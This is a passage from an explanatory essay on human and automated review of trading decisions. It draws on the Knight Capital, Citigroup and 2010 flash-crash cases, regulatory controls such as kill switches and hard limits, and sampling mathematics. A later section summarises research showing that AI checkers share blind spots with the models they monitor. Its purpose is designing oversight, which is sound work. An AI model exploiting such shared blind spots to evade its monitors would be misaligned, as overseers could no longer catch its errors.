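The two views of competition differ over who bears the loss. A firm that skips review and pays for its own mistakes may fall behind a careful rival, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. If other people pay for those mistakes, the firm keeps the time and wages it saved, and the careful rival falls behind. In the two-firm game, skipping review became the better choice again once nine-tenths of the loss fell on outsiders.

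Regulators have investigated three market accidents closely enough to show where much of the loss went. None involved modern AI. Two involved programs that followed fixed rules, and the third began with a person's typing error. These accidents are evidence of what happens when fast trading goes wrong, but not of how often an AI makes mistakes.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, which handled about 10 per cent of all trading in listed American shares, made trades that cost it more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, traced the causes in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order settling its case against the firm.

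Knight had written new code for its router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. Knight meant the code to replace an old function called Power Peg, which it had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, which had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program, and nobody tested whether Power Peg would still stop.

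In the last days of July, a technician copying the new code missed one of the router's eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written rule requiring one to. From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error message "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

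After the market opened, the eighth server ran Power Peg on 212 small customer orders and kept trading after each was complete. Senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit was not connected to the router, so exceeding it did not stop any orders. Engineers tried to repair the system while it was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers began running Power Peg too.

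In about 45 minutes, Knight's router made 4 million trades in the shares of 154 companies. The firm ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion it did not own. It eventually lost about $10 million for each minute of trading.

Knight bore that loss itself. It also paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under a rule on brokers' access to markets. The trading loss was nearly forty times the penalty. Knight's parent company ceased to be independent in July 2013, when it combined with another trading company, GETCO, to form KCG Holdings. The brokerage survived as a subsidiary.

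Some of the harm fell on outsiders. In the shares of 37 companies, Knight's orders made up more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10 per cent. The SEC found that some investors got worse prices as a result and others got better ones. Anyone who bought a share at a price Knight had pushed up paid too much, and the seller gained.

What happened to Knight supports the view that careless firms pay for their errors, but the prospect of paying had not made Knight careful. According to the SEC, a simple double-check of the copying could have prevented the episode. If that check had cost $100, it would have been worth making for even a one in 4.6 million chance of avoiding the loss. Knight also had time to make it without falling behind competitors, since the copying began five days before the new code was due to start trading.

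Knight had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks accidentally used test data to quote real prices and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but did not broadly check whether its other systems could also send wrong orders. A firm that would bear the whole loss may still leave out a cheap check because nobody there has imagined the failure. The firm can later lose business to competitors, but that does little to help anyone already harmed.

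### A person who approved $196 billion

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London office wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) explains how this mistakenly became an order for $444 billion, which the trader confirmed on screen before it went to market.

The trader typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field, so the system prepared to sell 58 million units of a share index, each worth about $7,700. The trader then checked a field that should have shown the total value. But a price feed had failed, so the system used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader had expected to see 58 million and continued.

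A warning box appeared with 711 messages, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some messages reported hard blocks, which stop an order. Most reported soft blocks, which a trader can override, and the trader overrode them all without reading to the end. The hard blocks cancelled $248 billion of the orders. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final box that showed the correct total for the remaining orders, about $196 billion.

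| Stage | Value of orders |
|---|---|
| What the trader meant to sell | $58 million |
| What the trader entered | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks | $248 billion |
| Rejected on entering the trading program | $7 billion |
| Suspended once trading had begun | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled the rest | $1.4 billion |

The people on the loop did no better. A desk covering for absent colleagues received 284 alerts about large orders and passed none of them on. Its staff were telephoning other desks and reading the news to find out why the market was falling. A second monitoring team emailed about the orders 20 minutes after the trader had noticed the mistake and cancelled them.

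Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside Britain stood just over 4 per cent below its previous close. Jacobsen, Skydsgaard and Cruise (2022) reported for Reuters that Stockholm's main index fell by as much as 8 per cent. It recovered most of that loss and closed 1.9 per cent below its opening level, according to Fortune (2022).

Bloomberg's *Citi’s Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades* put the temporary fall in the value of European shares at €300 billion. The harm was much smaller, because investors who did nothing got most of their money back within hours. The lasting losses fell on people who sold during those minutes, some of them automatically. John Plassard, a director at the financial firm Mirabaud & Cie, told Bloomberg that the real problem was the algorithms and stop orders (instructions to a broker to sell if the price falls to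 a chosen level) that the mistake had set off.

Suppose an investor had placed a stop order to sell 1,000 shares if the price fell from 100 kronor to 95. In a sudden fall, the shares might sell at 93. If the price returned to 98 by the afternoon, she would be 5,000 kronor worse off than if she had done nothing, and the buyer would have gained that amount. Nasdaq, which runs the Stockholm exchange, saw no reason to cancel the trades, according to investingLive's *Citi acknowledged that one of its trading desks was behind a flash* (2022), so sellers in this position bore the loss.

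Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. Two years later the FCA fined it £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) imposed a further £33.9 million. The two fines more than doubled what the mistake cost the bank.

The FCA based its fine on Citigroup's revenue, which it treated as an indication of the harm the bank might cause, rather than on what other investors had lost. It took the £480.8 million that the relevant desks had earned since 2013, multiplied this by 15 per cent for the seriousness of the breach, and then applied reductions of 45 per cent and 30 per cent. The money went to the regulator, so the fine gave Citigroup an incentive but did not compensate investors who had sold at the lowest prices.

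Earlier incentives had been too weak to fix Citigroup's trading controls. The Prudential Regulation Authority had repeatedly criticised the controls, and a smaller accident in 2018 had cost the bank $2.7 million. Yet between January 2020 and February 2021, its equity derivatives traders changed one limit on trade size 985 times without the approval that its policy required. Strict limits inconvenience traders every day, while shareholders bear most of a large trading loss. Making the firm pay may therefore do little unless the firm passes the incentive on to the people who work with its controls.

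### The sale that sped itself up

Losses are even harder to assign when no single mistake explains them. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indexes that were already down by over 4 per cent fell another 5 to 6 per cent in minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Staff from the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated this "flash crash" and published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Can Turtles Fly's blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints the report's summary.

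At 2:32 p.m., a group of mutual funds began selling 75,000 futures contracts that tracked the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the group was selling them to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. In an earlier sale of similar size, the group had used both manual orders and programs that took account of price and time, and had needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. This time, the program sold 75,000 in 20 minutes, when traders were already nervous.

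High-frequency traders probably bought many of the first contracts. They rarely hold a large position for long, so they soon began to sell, often to each other. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

This trading raised the volume, which made the funds' program sell faster although few new buyers had arrived. For example, if 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell 900 in the next. If traders then passed the same contracts back and forth until the volume reached 30,000, the program would sell 2,700. The futures fell 3 per cent in four minutes and another 1.7 per cent in 15 seconds before an automatic five-second pause gave buyers time to return.

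By then the fall had spread to shares, because some traders were buying the cheap futures and selling the matching shares. Many firms' systems stopped automatically so that people could decide whether to continue. Those people had good reasons to be cautious, because the prices might be errors, the exchanges might cancel trades later, or a catastrophe might have happened they had not yet heard about. Many firms offered to buy fewer shares or to pay less for them, and a significant number withdrew completely.

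Each of these human decisions was reasonable, but together they removed buyers when the market most needed them. Over 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny a share or less. Many came from ordinary investors' orders. The exchanges later cancelled all of those trades, but they did not cancel the trade of someone who had sold at half the earlier price.

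In *Crash Cart*, Bart Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, concluded that there was "no one culprit". An analyst reviewing the funds' program could have objected that it had no minimum price, but she could not have foreseen how the high-frequency traders would respond or which firms would withdraw. The funds bore part of the loss by selling their contracts at low prices, but much of the rest fell on strangers.

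### The thin record of losses from AI agents

Losses caused by AI agents in 2025 and 2026 are much less well documented. No regulator appears to have published a step-by-step account of an agent's mistake in trading or payments, as the SEC did for Knight. The best evidence comes from the six-month study of agents trading with real money, in which one group lost money. But those losses came from many poor trades and presumably fell on the people who set up the agents, so they do not show how an unreviewed decision harms outsiders.

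The shortage of cases is weak evidence that agents are safe. Few firms in the British survey expected to let agents execute trades or start payments, so there have been few opportunities for a large accident. A firm may also quietly refund wrong payments sent by its agent. Predicting who would pay for an agent's serious error therefore requires reasoning largely from older cases.

### Sound decisions that fail together

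AI could make simultaneous selling, a feature of the flash crash, more common if many firms come to rely on similar models. Suppose ten firms each use an AI that wrongly recommends a large sale on one day in fifty. If their errors are independent, five or more firms will receive the bad recommendation on the same day less than once in a million days. If they all use the same model and the same news, all ten will receive it on one day in fifty. An analyst who studied only her own firm's record would see the same error rate in both cases.

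Firms can also harm each other when the recommendation is correct. Suppose ten firms each sell two million of the manufacturer's shares on the same day. The square-root rule used earlier to estimate the effect of a sale implies that one firm selling alone would lower the average price by 1 per cent, while all ten together would lower it by 3.16 per cent. Each firm would then lose about $3.2 million on its $100 million holding.

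If one of the ten firms did not sell, the other nine would lower the price by only 3 per cent. Its sale therefore costs them 0.16 per cent of their $900 million, or about $1.5 million. The seller leaves this external loss out of its calculation. The analyst could check every fact, approve the sale correctly and still add to the other firms' losses, because she cannot see their nine orders waiting for approval. If she did learn of them, her best response might be to sell sooner.

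It is unclear how often firms with similar AI would act alike. Identical language models sometimes made opposite choices in the European Central Bank's game. But firms with different models can still sell at the same time if they react to the same fall in prices.

### What making firms pay can correct

Liability can make a firm pay for losses it causes that would otherwise fall on others. It works best when investigators can trace the harm and the firm can afford to pay. If a bank must refund every wrong payment its AI makes, it has a reason to buy any check that costs less than the refunds it prevents. A rival that skips such checks must also refund its mistakes, so the careful bank is at less of a disadvantage.

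If investigators trace only some losses to the firm responsible, the payment for each traced loss has to be larger to have the same effect. Suppose a mistake costs outsiders $10 million and investigators identify the firm responsible one time in four. If the firm pays $10 million each time it is identified, it expects to pay only $2.5 million per mistake. It would have to pay $40 million each time to take the full loss into account in advance.

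A firm cannot pay more than it has, however. Suppose a firm has $500 million and runs a one in 1,000 chance each year of a mistake that costs other people $2 billion. A reviewer who would prevent that mistake costs $1 million a year. Hiring her is worthwhile for society, since the expected harm is $2 million a year. But the firm can lose at most $500 million, so its own expected loss is only $500,000 a year, and it saves money by not hiring her. A rival with $100 million has an expected loss of $100,000 a year and even less reason to hire her. Requiring firms to hold more capital or insurance would reduce this advantage.

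Correlated losses are harder to correct. A firm that honestly sells its own shares seldom owes other shareholders anything for the lower price. Even if the law did make sellers pay, dividing the liability among them would be difficult. A common legal test considers what would have happened without the defendant's act. If any one of the ten sales had not taken place, the price would have fallen by 3 per cent instead of 3.16, so each firm would be responsible for 0.16 percentage points. Together the ten firms would be responsible for 1.6 points, which leaves about half of the fall unassigned.

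Liability also does not favour human review over other precautions. A firm that must pay for its mistakes will look for the cheapest way to prevent them, which may not involve a person. Citigroup's New York desk already had a hard block on the total value of a basket of shares, set at $4 billion in 2022. The FCA found that a similar block in London would have stopped the whole order before any of it reached the market.

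## Designing review that keeps pace with the decisions

A hard block like the one Citigroup's London desk lacked acts instantly, even when nobody is paying attention. Trading firms rely on such controls because their staff cannot read every order. In his speech *Renaissance at market speed* (2026), Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told traders that "at market speed, you can't have a human approving every decision". He said successful firms consider risks and controls at every stage.

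People in these firms still exercise judgement, mostly before and after trading. Before trading starts, they approve the strategy, its tests and its limits. During trading, automatic controls block orders without human approval. Afterwards, people investigate the alarms and review a sample of the decisions.

The law requires much of this. America's Market Access Rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), covers brokers and dealers that trade on an exchange or give customers access to one. The SEC first enforced it against Knight Capital. In the EU, investment firms that trade by algorithm must follow technical standards called RTS 6, set out in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016). The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) explains how the EU's markets regulator, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), expects supervisors to apply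 those standards. The briefing is not binding. Its guidance on automatic controls grew out of an inquiry that followed the 2022 crash in Nordic shares, which Citigroup set off.

### Whether the analyst's approval is enough

According to ESMA, these rules can apply to a firm even if its analyst approves every sale. EU law defines algorithmic trading as involving "limited or no human intervention", and ESMA considers an order to meet that definition if an algorithm settled any of its details, such as whether to trade, when, at what price or how many shares, even if a trader then approved it.

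If the AI tells the analyst that the manufacturer's shares look overpriced, and she decides to sell two million of them and telephones a broker, that is ordinary trading. If the AI proposes selling two million shares at ten o'clock and she clicks "approve", it is algorithmic trading, and the firm needs all the controls that go with it. Both are tool mode in Karnofsky's sense, because a person acts on what the AI displays. ESMA treats them differently because it thinks the risk comes from the details that the algorithm sets.

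Pre-action review therefore supplements the other controls. The AI Act adds little here because its article on human oversight applies to high-risk systems, and ESMA notes that the Act does not currently class AI-based trading as high-risk.

### Before trading: approving the strategy

Under RTS 6, a person chosen by senior management must authorise each trading algorithm before the firm uses it, and again before any substantial update. The firm must first test, separately from its live systems, that the algorithm does nothing unintended, keeps working when markets are under stress, and can be switched off. It must also set limits in advance on how many different securities the algorithm may trade, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and how many markets it may use. Once a year, the firm must check that its systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades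 from the previous six months.

For the AI's sale, this stage takes place weeks before the news arrives. A committee reviews a program that sells shares after bad news about a company. An engineer tests it on old announcements and finds that it sometimes confuses companies with similar names. The committee then requires the program to match each company's registration number before it sells. This prevents this morning's mistake even though nobody reads the recommendation. But if nobody thinks to test for similar names, the committee has in effect approved every such mistake in advance.

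Reviewers can cover far more decisions by approving a strategy than by reviewing each decision separately. If the committee's members spend 40 hours on a program that then makes 10,000 decisions, that averages about 14 seconds per decision, and no decision has to wait. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would take 1,667 hours.

The approval also has to keep up with changes. RTS 6 requires a review before any material change to a live trading system, and bigger changes need a deeper review. Knight Capital lacked this kind of check. Changes are harder to define with AI, because many models learn continually from new data. ESMA says firms should consider testing again after certain changes, including retraining a machine-learning component. It also warns that many small adjustments could add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

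Suppose a firm retrains its AI every night, and each new version places orders 1 per cent larger than the last. If the firm retests only when a new version differs from the previous night's by 10 per cent, it will never retest, even though orders will be 12 times their original size after 250 trading days. If it instead compares each version with the last one it tested, it will retest after ten nights.

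The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined how ten firms that trade with their own money follow the British version of these rules. The firms introduced new algorithms slowly and in stages, and some began with small pilot trades that staff studied closely. When firms moved an algorithm to a new market, they reviewed it as thoroughly as a new one, even if it had worked elsewhere for years. Weaknesses included unsophisticated simulations at some firms and reliance on the vendor's tests at those that used other companies' algorithms.

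Some of these firms are very fast traders, so a firm can trade quickly and still have slow human review, as long as the review happens before trading begins. The FCA's findings do not show whether firms would be as patient if the checks were voluntary, because the law requires all of them to do these checks.

### During trading: limits that act at once

The Market Access Rule requires a broker's controls to reject orders that would take a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit, orders with an unsuitable price or size, and orders that look like duplicates. The broker must keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control, so a customer cannot raise a limit. The broker's chief executive certifies every year that the controls comply with the rule.

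RTS 6 requires similar limits and a kill switch. It also requires a limit on how many times a strategy may repeat, after which the system switches itself off until a designated person turns it back on.

ESMA distinguishes hard blocks, which firms must have, from soft blocks, which it strongly recommends. A trader may not override a hard block, even with a colleague's consent, or get around it by splitting the order into smaller pieces. To let the order through, the firm must review the limit, and its risk and compliance staff must take part in any change. For soft blocks, ESMA recommends requiring the trader to do something active, such as retyping the details. At Citigroup, the trader could dismiss hundreds of warnings without reading them.

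Suppose the AI recommends selling the two million shares at $50, and a program will split the sale into 4,000 orders of 500 shares. The firm might set these limits, which are invented for illustration.

| Control | Setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Soft block on the whole sale | $5 million | The sale waits until the analyst confirms it |
| Hard block on the whole sale | $150 million | This sale may go ahead, but a mistaken order for 20 million shares may not |
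| Limit on the running total | Two million shares | A program that resends late orders cannot sell too many |
| Price limits | 2 per cent below the last price, 5 per cent below the opening price | No order goes out far below the market |
| Message limit | Ten orders a second | A fault cannot flood the exchange |
| Limit on repeats | Five sales a day | A sixth sale switches the program off until someone restarts it |

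Each small order is worth $25,000, so a limit on single orders would not catch a $100 million sale split into such orders. ESMA therefore expects firms to apply their limits to the original order and the running total as well as to each small order.

The message limit shows why these controls must act without waiting for a person. RTS 6 requires systems to alert staff within five seconds of a problem. If a fault makes the program send 100 orders of $25,000 every second, it will have sent $12.5 million in orders after five seconds. If the person watching takes another minute to understand the alert and press the kill switch, the program will send a further $150 million. A limit of ten orders a second would block the eleventh order, after $250,000.

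ESMA expects both the trader in charge and an independent risk function to monitor the program while it trades. It does not regard the head of a trading desk as independent of the desk's traders.

The analyst still has her ten minutes for the $100 million sale, because the soft block sends it to her. A $4 million sale goes through at once. The firm has decided in advance which delays it will accept.

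### Why the limits sit outside the AI

FMSB stresses that these controls are separate from the AI whose orders they check. In one of its case studies, a currency dealer uses language models to turn news into signals, other models to predict prices from those signals, and a learning program to quote prices and plan trades based on the predictions. The last step before the market is a set of limits on price, size and position that contains no AI, so errors in the earlier steps cannot commit the firm to more than the limits allow.

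Because of this separation, staff can test a limit without understanding the AI model. They can send the gateway an order for $151 million and see whether it blocks the order. The result still holds after the firm retrains the AI, because retraining does not change the gateway. All ten firms in the FCA's review had adequate controls of this kind. Many ran them on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm. But some firms had not clearly recorded who was responsible for the limits.

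A control can be independent of the AI and still rely on the same faulty data. At Citigroup, a failed price feed made the displayed order value useless. If the trading firm's gateway multiplies the number of shares by a price of zero, every order looks small enough to pass.

ESMA also wants firms to consider the AI when they set the limits. It notes that some traders use advanced AI, including generative AI, to produce signals that conventional algorithms then act on, often with no human involvement. This is compatible with FMSB's statement that it knows of no generative AI in direct trading applications, because the conventional algorithms place the orders. But a limit that suited the old signals may be too loose if the new ones can all change direction at the same time.

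### Bad decisions that break no limit

A size limit does not separate good sales from bad ones. If the AI sells $4 million of shares because of news about the wrong company, every control in the table would allow the sale.

Small steps can also add up to a large loss. Suppose the mistaken news leads the AI to sell 100,000 shares a day for 20 trading days. It would sell the whole holding without ever needing the analyst's approval. ESMA's warning about orders cut into pieces does not help here, because the 20 sales are separate decisions, not parts of one original order. The firm would also need a limit on how much a holding may change in a month.

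In an example from FMSB, an AI treats short-term price movements caused by its own trades as market signals. Its sales push the price down, and it responds by selling faster. If the only price limit were 2 per cent below the last price, ten sales in a row, each at that limit, could take the price from $50 to $40.85. RTS 6 therefore requires price limits over a period of time as well as for each order. With the second limit in the table, 5 per cent below the opening price, the gateway would block the third sale.

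Each such gap has its own remedy, but someone has to anticipate it first. Where limits do not constrain an AI well enough, FMSB suggests adding detective controls to check for unexpected results and forbidden patterns of behaviour.

### After trading: records and alarms

RTS 6 requires firms to run an automatic surveillance system that checks all their orders for signs of market manipulation. It must be able to replay the orders and produce its alerts by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of that day if the process involves manual work. Firms must also compare their own records with those of exchanges and brokers. In America, the Market Access Rule requires that surveillance staff receive reports of trades immediately.

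The mistaken sale could pass all of this. Selling shares by mistake is not manipulation, and the firm's records of the sale match the exchange's. The loss will show up in the firm's results, but so will many losses from sensible decisions. To find the cause, somebody has to look at why the AI sold, which they can do only if the firm kept the news item with the order.

Regulators and firms differ on how well anyone can answer that question. RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work. ESMA concludes that the algorithms should be explainable and that firms must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. FMSB expects such explanations to have practical limits, and Rathi accepts that people may not be able to understand why a system made certain trading decisions. A firm can more easily meet ESMA's demand if its AI supplies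 one signal to a readable program than if the AI runs the whole strategy.

The people who handle alarms can become a bottleneck too. The FCA found that at some firms a few staff were responsible for a large volume of alerts about possible market abuse. Like the overloaded code reviewer, they are tempted to skim. Some firms guard against this by having a second person examine a random selection of closed alerts.

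### Choosing which decisions a person sees

The analyst can study perhaps 30 of the AI's 3,000 daily recommendations if each takes her ten minutes, so she needs a way to choose which ones.

Wei You Pan, writing in The Business Times, suggests deciding when a person should review an AI decision by considering its effect on the customer, the money at risk, whether anyone can reverse it, and how uncertain it is. He thinks a suspected fraud or a large transfer to a new recipient may deserve human judgement, while an AI agent can assemble documents without it. He says banks need evidence about where human review catches serious problems and where it only adds delay, though he offers no formula for judging whether a checkpoint works. He accepts that a checkpoint may be worth keeping for accountability even if the person rarely intervenes.

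The break-even rule expresses most of his factors in money by multiplying the chance of an error by the share the analyst catches and by the resulting loss. Size makes the biggest difference. Suppose an error costs $500,000 in 100 large recommendations and $5,000 in the other 2,900. One recommendation in a hundred is wrong in both groups, and the analyst catches 60 per cent of the errors she sees. She saves an average of $3,870 a day if she picks 30 cases at random from the whole list, compared with $90,000 if she picks all 30 from the large ones.

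The cost of an error depends partly on whether it can be reversed. If the firm sells $500,000 of a heavily traded share by mistake, it can buy the shares back within minutes and may lose only $2,000. If it sends $500,000 to a fraudster, it may never recover the money. So the analyst should review the payment first, even though the amounts are equal.

Uncertainty is harder to use because the estimate often comes from the AI itself. Suppose the AI marks 200 of its 3,000 recommendations as uncertain, and 20 of the day's 30 errors are among them. A reviewer who reads those 200 will encounter an error in one case out of ten instead of one in a hundred, which gives her more reason to stay alert. But the other ten errors are among the 2,800 recommendations the AI did not mark, so she never reviews them.

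### What a random sample can find

A firm can look for such confident errors by checking some of the remaining decisions at random. If a share p of them is bad, and a reviewer examines n, the chance that she sees at least one bad decision is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A reviewer who checks 300 decisions at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one bad decision if 1 per cent are bad, but only a 26 per cent chance if 0.1 per cent are. To have a 95 per cent chance in the second case, she needs about 3,000 checks. At ten minutes each, that takes 500 hours instead of 50. As a rough rule, the number of checks needed for a 95 per cent chance is three divided by the share of decisions that are bad.

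These figures are correct only if she recognises every bad decision she examines. If she recognises only 60 per cent of them, 300 checks give her an 84 per cent chance of finding at least one when 1 per cent of decisions are bad, and a 16 per cent chance when 0.1 per cent are. The firm can estimate the share she recognises by planting errors among the decisions she checks.

If a reviewer checks a random sample of 300 decisions and finds no bad ones, the firm can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 1 per cent of the AI's decisions are bad, even assuming she recognises every bad decision she checks. An AI that makes 3,000 decisions a day could therefore still be making nearly 30 bad ones a day.

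Sampling also takes time to find a new problem. Suppose the analyst checks 30 decisions at random each evening, and a new fault makes 1 per cent of the AI's decisions bad. She has a 26 per cent chance of seeing a bad decision each evening, so she will take almost four days on average to find one. By then the AI will have made about 115 bad decisions. The firm can tolerate that if each costs a few hundred dollars and somebody corrects the fault once she reports it. If one bad decision could ruin the firm, sampling is the wrong method, and she should review every decision of that kind before it takes effect.

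Selection and sampling therefore work best together. The firm could spend most of the analyst's time on large, irreversible and uncertain decisions, and the rest on a random sample of everything else. The sample takes more time per error found, but it can reveal that the rules for selecting cases have stopped working.

### A second AI as reviewer

The analyst spends much of her ten minutes looking for problems. A second AI could search for them and leave her to judge what it finds.

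In the simplest arrangement, critique, the second AI reads the recommendation and lists possible mistakes, which are easier for the analyst to check than to find. For example, it might point out that the announcement about the lost customer carries another company's registration number. The analyst can confirm this in a minute by comparing the two numbers.

A faster review can be worth more than a slower one that catches more errors. In the earlier break-even example, an opportunity worth $10,000 had a decay time of one hour, and a ten-minute review that caught 60 per cent of errors gained the firm $815. Suppose the critic cuts the review to one minute and $5 of the analyst's time, but the analyst then catches only half the errors. The delay costs $165 instead of $1,535, and the gain rises to $1,830. Review is now worthwhile for decay times down to about four and a half minutes, compared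 with 37 minutes before. That would make it practical in many races that last minutes, though still impossible in those that last microseconds.

The critic can also decide which recommendations the analyst reads. Suppose 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. The critic flags 16 of those, along with 98 of the 980 good ones. She reads 114 recommendations instead of 1,000, which saves 89 per cent of her time, and the other 886 go ahead at once. If she recognises 60 per cent of the errors she sees, she catches between nine and ten instead of twelve. (These figures are invented, and a critic with more false alarms or fewer catches would do worse.)

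In a debate, one AI argues for selling the shares and another for keeping them, and each tries to expose mistakes in the other's case. The analyst judges the debate. She doesn't need to check every statement, because each AI has a reason to attack the other's weakest claim, so she can concentrate on the points they dispute. If one AI claims that the customer accounted for a third of sales and the other produces accounts showing a twentieth, she only has to open the accounts. Debate fails if both AIs accept the same false premise. If both AIs wrongly treat the news as being about the manufacturer, they may argue at length about what the lost customer was worth without mentioning the mistake. The analyst also has to read the argument, which takes time she may not have.

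Automated code review is critique applied to programs. The software company that doubled its output came to rely on it. That shows how readily a firm under pressure will turn to AI reviewers, but it is not evidence of how many faults they catch.

According to *When Does a Second Model Help* (2026), even strong models detected few errors in two sets of test cases published in 2024, ReaLMistake and BIG-Bench Mistake. On CriticBench, another set from the same year, stronger models were better at criticising weaker ones. Models have improved greatly since then, so these results are weak evidence of how many errors a current model would detect. But the CriticBench result suggests a problem for a firm that uses its most capable model to make recommendations, because only weaker models are left to check them.

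### Shared blind spots

The main objection to using a second AI, which Catalini and colleagues raised, is that it may share the first one's blind spots. Agreement between two accurate models is weak evidence about whether they share blind spots. If each is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will still be right on 81 per cent of questions. Researchers therefore have to look at what the models do when they are wrong, or adjust for their accuracy.

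*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, using over 350 models. The figure was about 60 per cent on one set of tests, according to the summary in *When Does a Second Model Help*. If two models chose among the wrong answers at random on a question with four options, they would agree a third of the time. Some of the excess may arise because certain wrong answers are closer to the truth, so any capable model is more likely to choose them. Whatever the cause, a firm that relies on a second model's agreement will miss the errors that both models make.

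Using AI to review AI may become less reliable as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models were more alike, even after correcting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Their similarity increased only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty did not explain the trend. As AI improves, people find its mistakes harder to see and have more reason to let another AI do the checking, but that AI also becomes more likely to make the same mistakes.

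The evidence is mixed on whether buying the second model from another company makes it less likely to share the first model's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found substantially more correlation between models from the same developer, or with the same underlying design. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that when models judged which answers were preferable, judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. The first result comes largely from multiple-choice questions, which may account for the difference. The analyst's decision to approve or reject a sale is closer to judging, where changing the provider made little difference.

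Even a different kind of AI may repeat the errors it is meant to catch. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper, faster systems built to grade work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one such system's confident errors, so passing cases from one kind of judge to the other improved the results only slightly. The cause could be shared training or unwritten conventions among the people who supplied the correct grades, but the data could not separate the two.

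Suppose the trading firm's AI makes 20 errors in 1,000 recommendations, and the firm adds two AI checkers that each miss a fifth of ordinary errors. If the checkers' mistakes were independent, an average of 0.8 errors would get past both. But suppose half of the 20 errors come from a confusing news feed that misleads all three models. Those ten get through, along with an average of 0.4 of the others, for a total of 10.4. A manager who saw the three models agree and assumed they were independent would underestimate the number of remaining errors by a factor of 13. A third checker misled by the same feed would remove almost none of them.

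*Agreement Overstates Evidence* proposes giving less weight to agreement among judges whose errors are correlated. To do this, a firm has to know how much its checkers overlap. *When Does a Second Model Help* measures overlap as the number of defects that both models find, divided by the number that at least one finds. If each finds 60 defects and 50 are the same, they find 70 between them, and the overlap is 50/70, or 71 per cent. The measure leaves out defects that neither model finds, which are the most dangerous ones. If the firm had planted 100 defects for the test, it would know that both models missed the same 30, whereas two independent checkers with the same ability would both miss only 16 on average.

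The firm may gain more by giving the checker different information than by choosing a different model. A second AI that reads the same news feed can easily confuse the same two companies. A short program that compares the registration number in the announcement with the one attached to the shares doesn't rely on names, and it runs in a fraction of a second. If the analyst promised a client not to sell yet and nobody recorded it, neither AI can flag the sale for that reason, however different the two models are.

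## Rules that slow every competitor at once

The trading firm's rival can still sell first, however well the firm organises its own review. A rule that made both firms wait would remove that advantage.

Suppose a regulator banned all trading in a company's shares for ten minutes after it published important news. The analyst could read the recommendation in that time, and the price could not move while she did. The firm would have to wait whether or not anyone checked, so the largest cost in the break-even rule, the cost of delay, would disappear. Review would be worthwhile whenever p × c × L exceeded w. With the figures used earlier, a $50 review would prevent an average loss of $2,400. The rival would save only the $50 by skipping the check, because it could not trade any sooner.

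When the ten minutes ended, however, both firms would send their orders at the same instant, and the firm with the faster computer would still trade first. The delay would also hurt everyone else, including an investor who needed cash at once for reasons unrelated to the news.

### Trading in batches

Most exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive, so microseconds can decide who gets a trade. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) propose frequent batch auctions instead. An exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then execute them together at the single price where buyers want as many shares as sellers offer. Arriving first within the interval would give a trader no advantage.

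Suppose a dealer offers 1,000 shares at $50.00 when news raises their value to $50.10. On an ordinary exchange, the first fast trader to accept the offer makes 10 cents a share, or $100, at the dealer's expense. In a batch auction, several traders can bid before the interval ends. If one bids $50.09 for 1,000 shares and another bids $50.08, the higher bidder gets them. If the exchange sets the price halfway between the two bids, at $50.085, the winner makes $15 and the dealer loses $15 instead of $100. More bidders would push the price closer to $50.10. The slides *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate* describe this as moving competition from speed to price.

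Speed still matters when news arrives just before an auction. If news arrives at a random moment in an interval of length T, and one trader is faster than another by d, there is a d/T chance that the faster trader gets into an auction that the slower one misses. With auctions every tenth of a second, the average gap of 79 microseconds that Aquilina and colleagues measured in London would matter for about one in 1,270 pieces of news.

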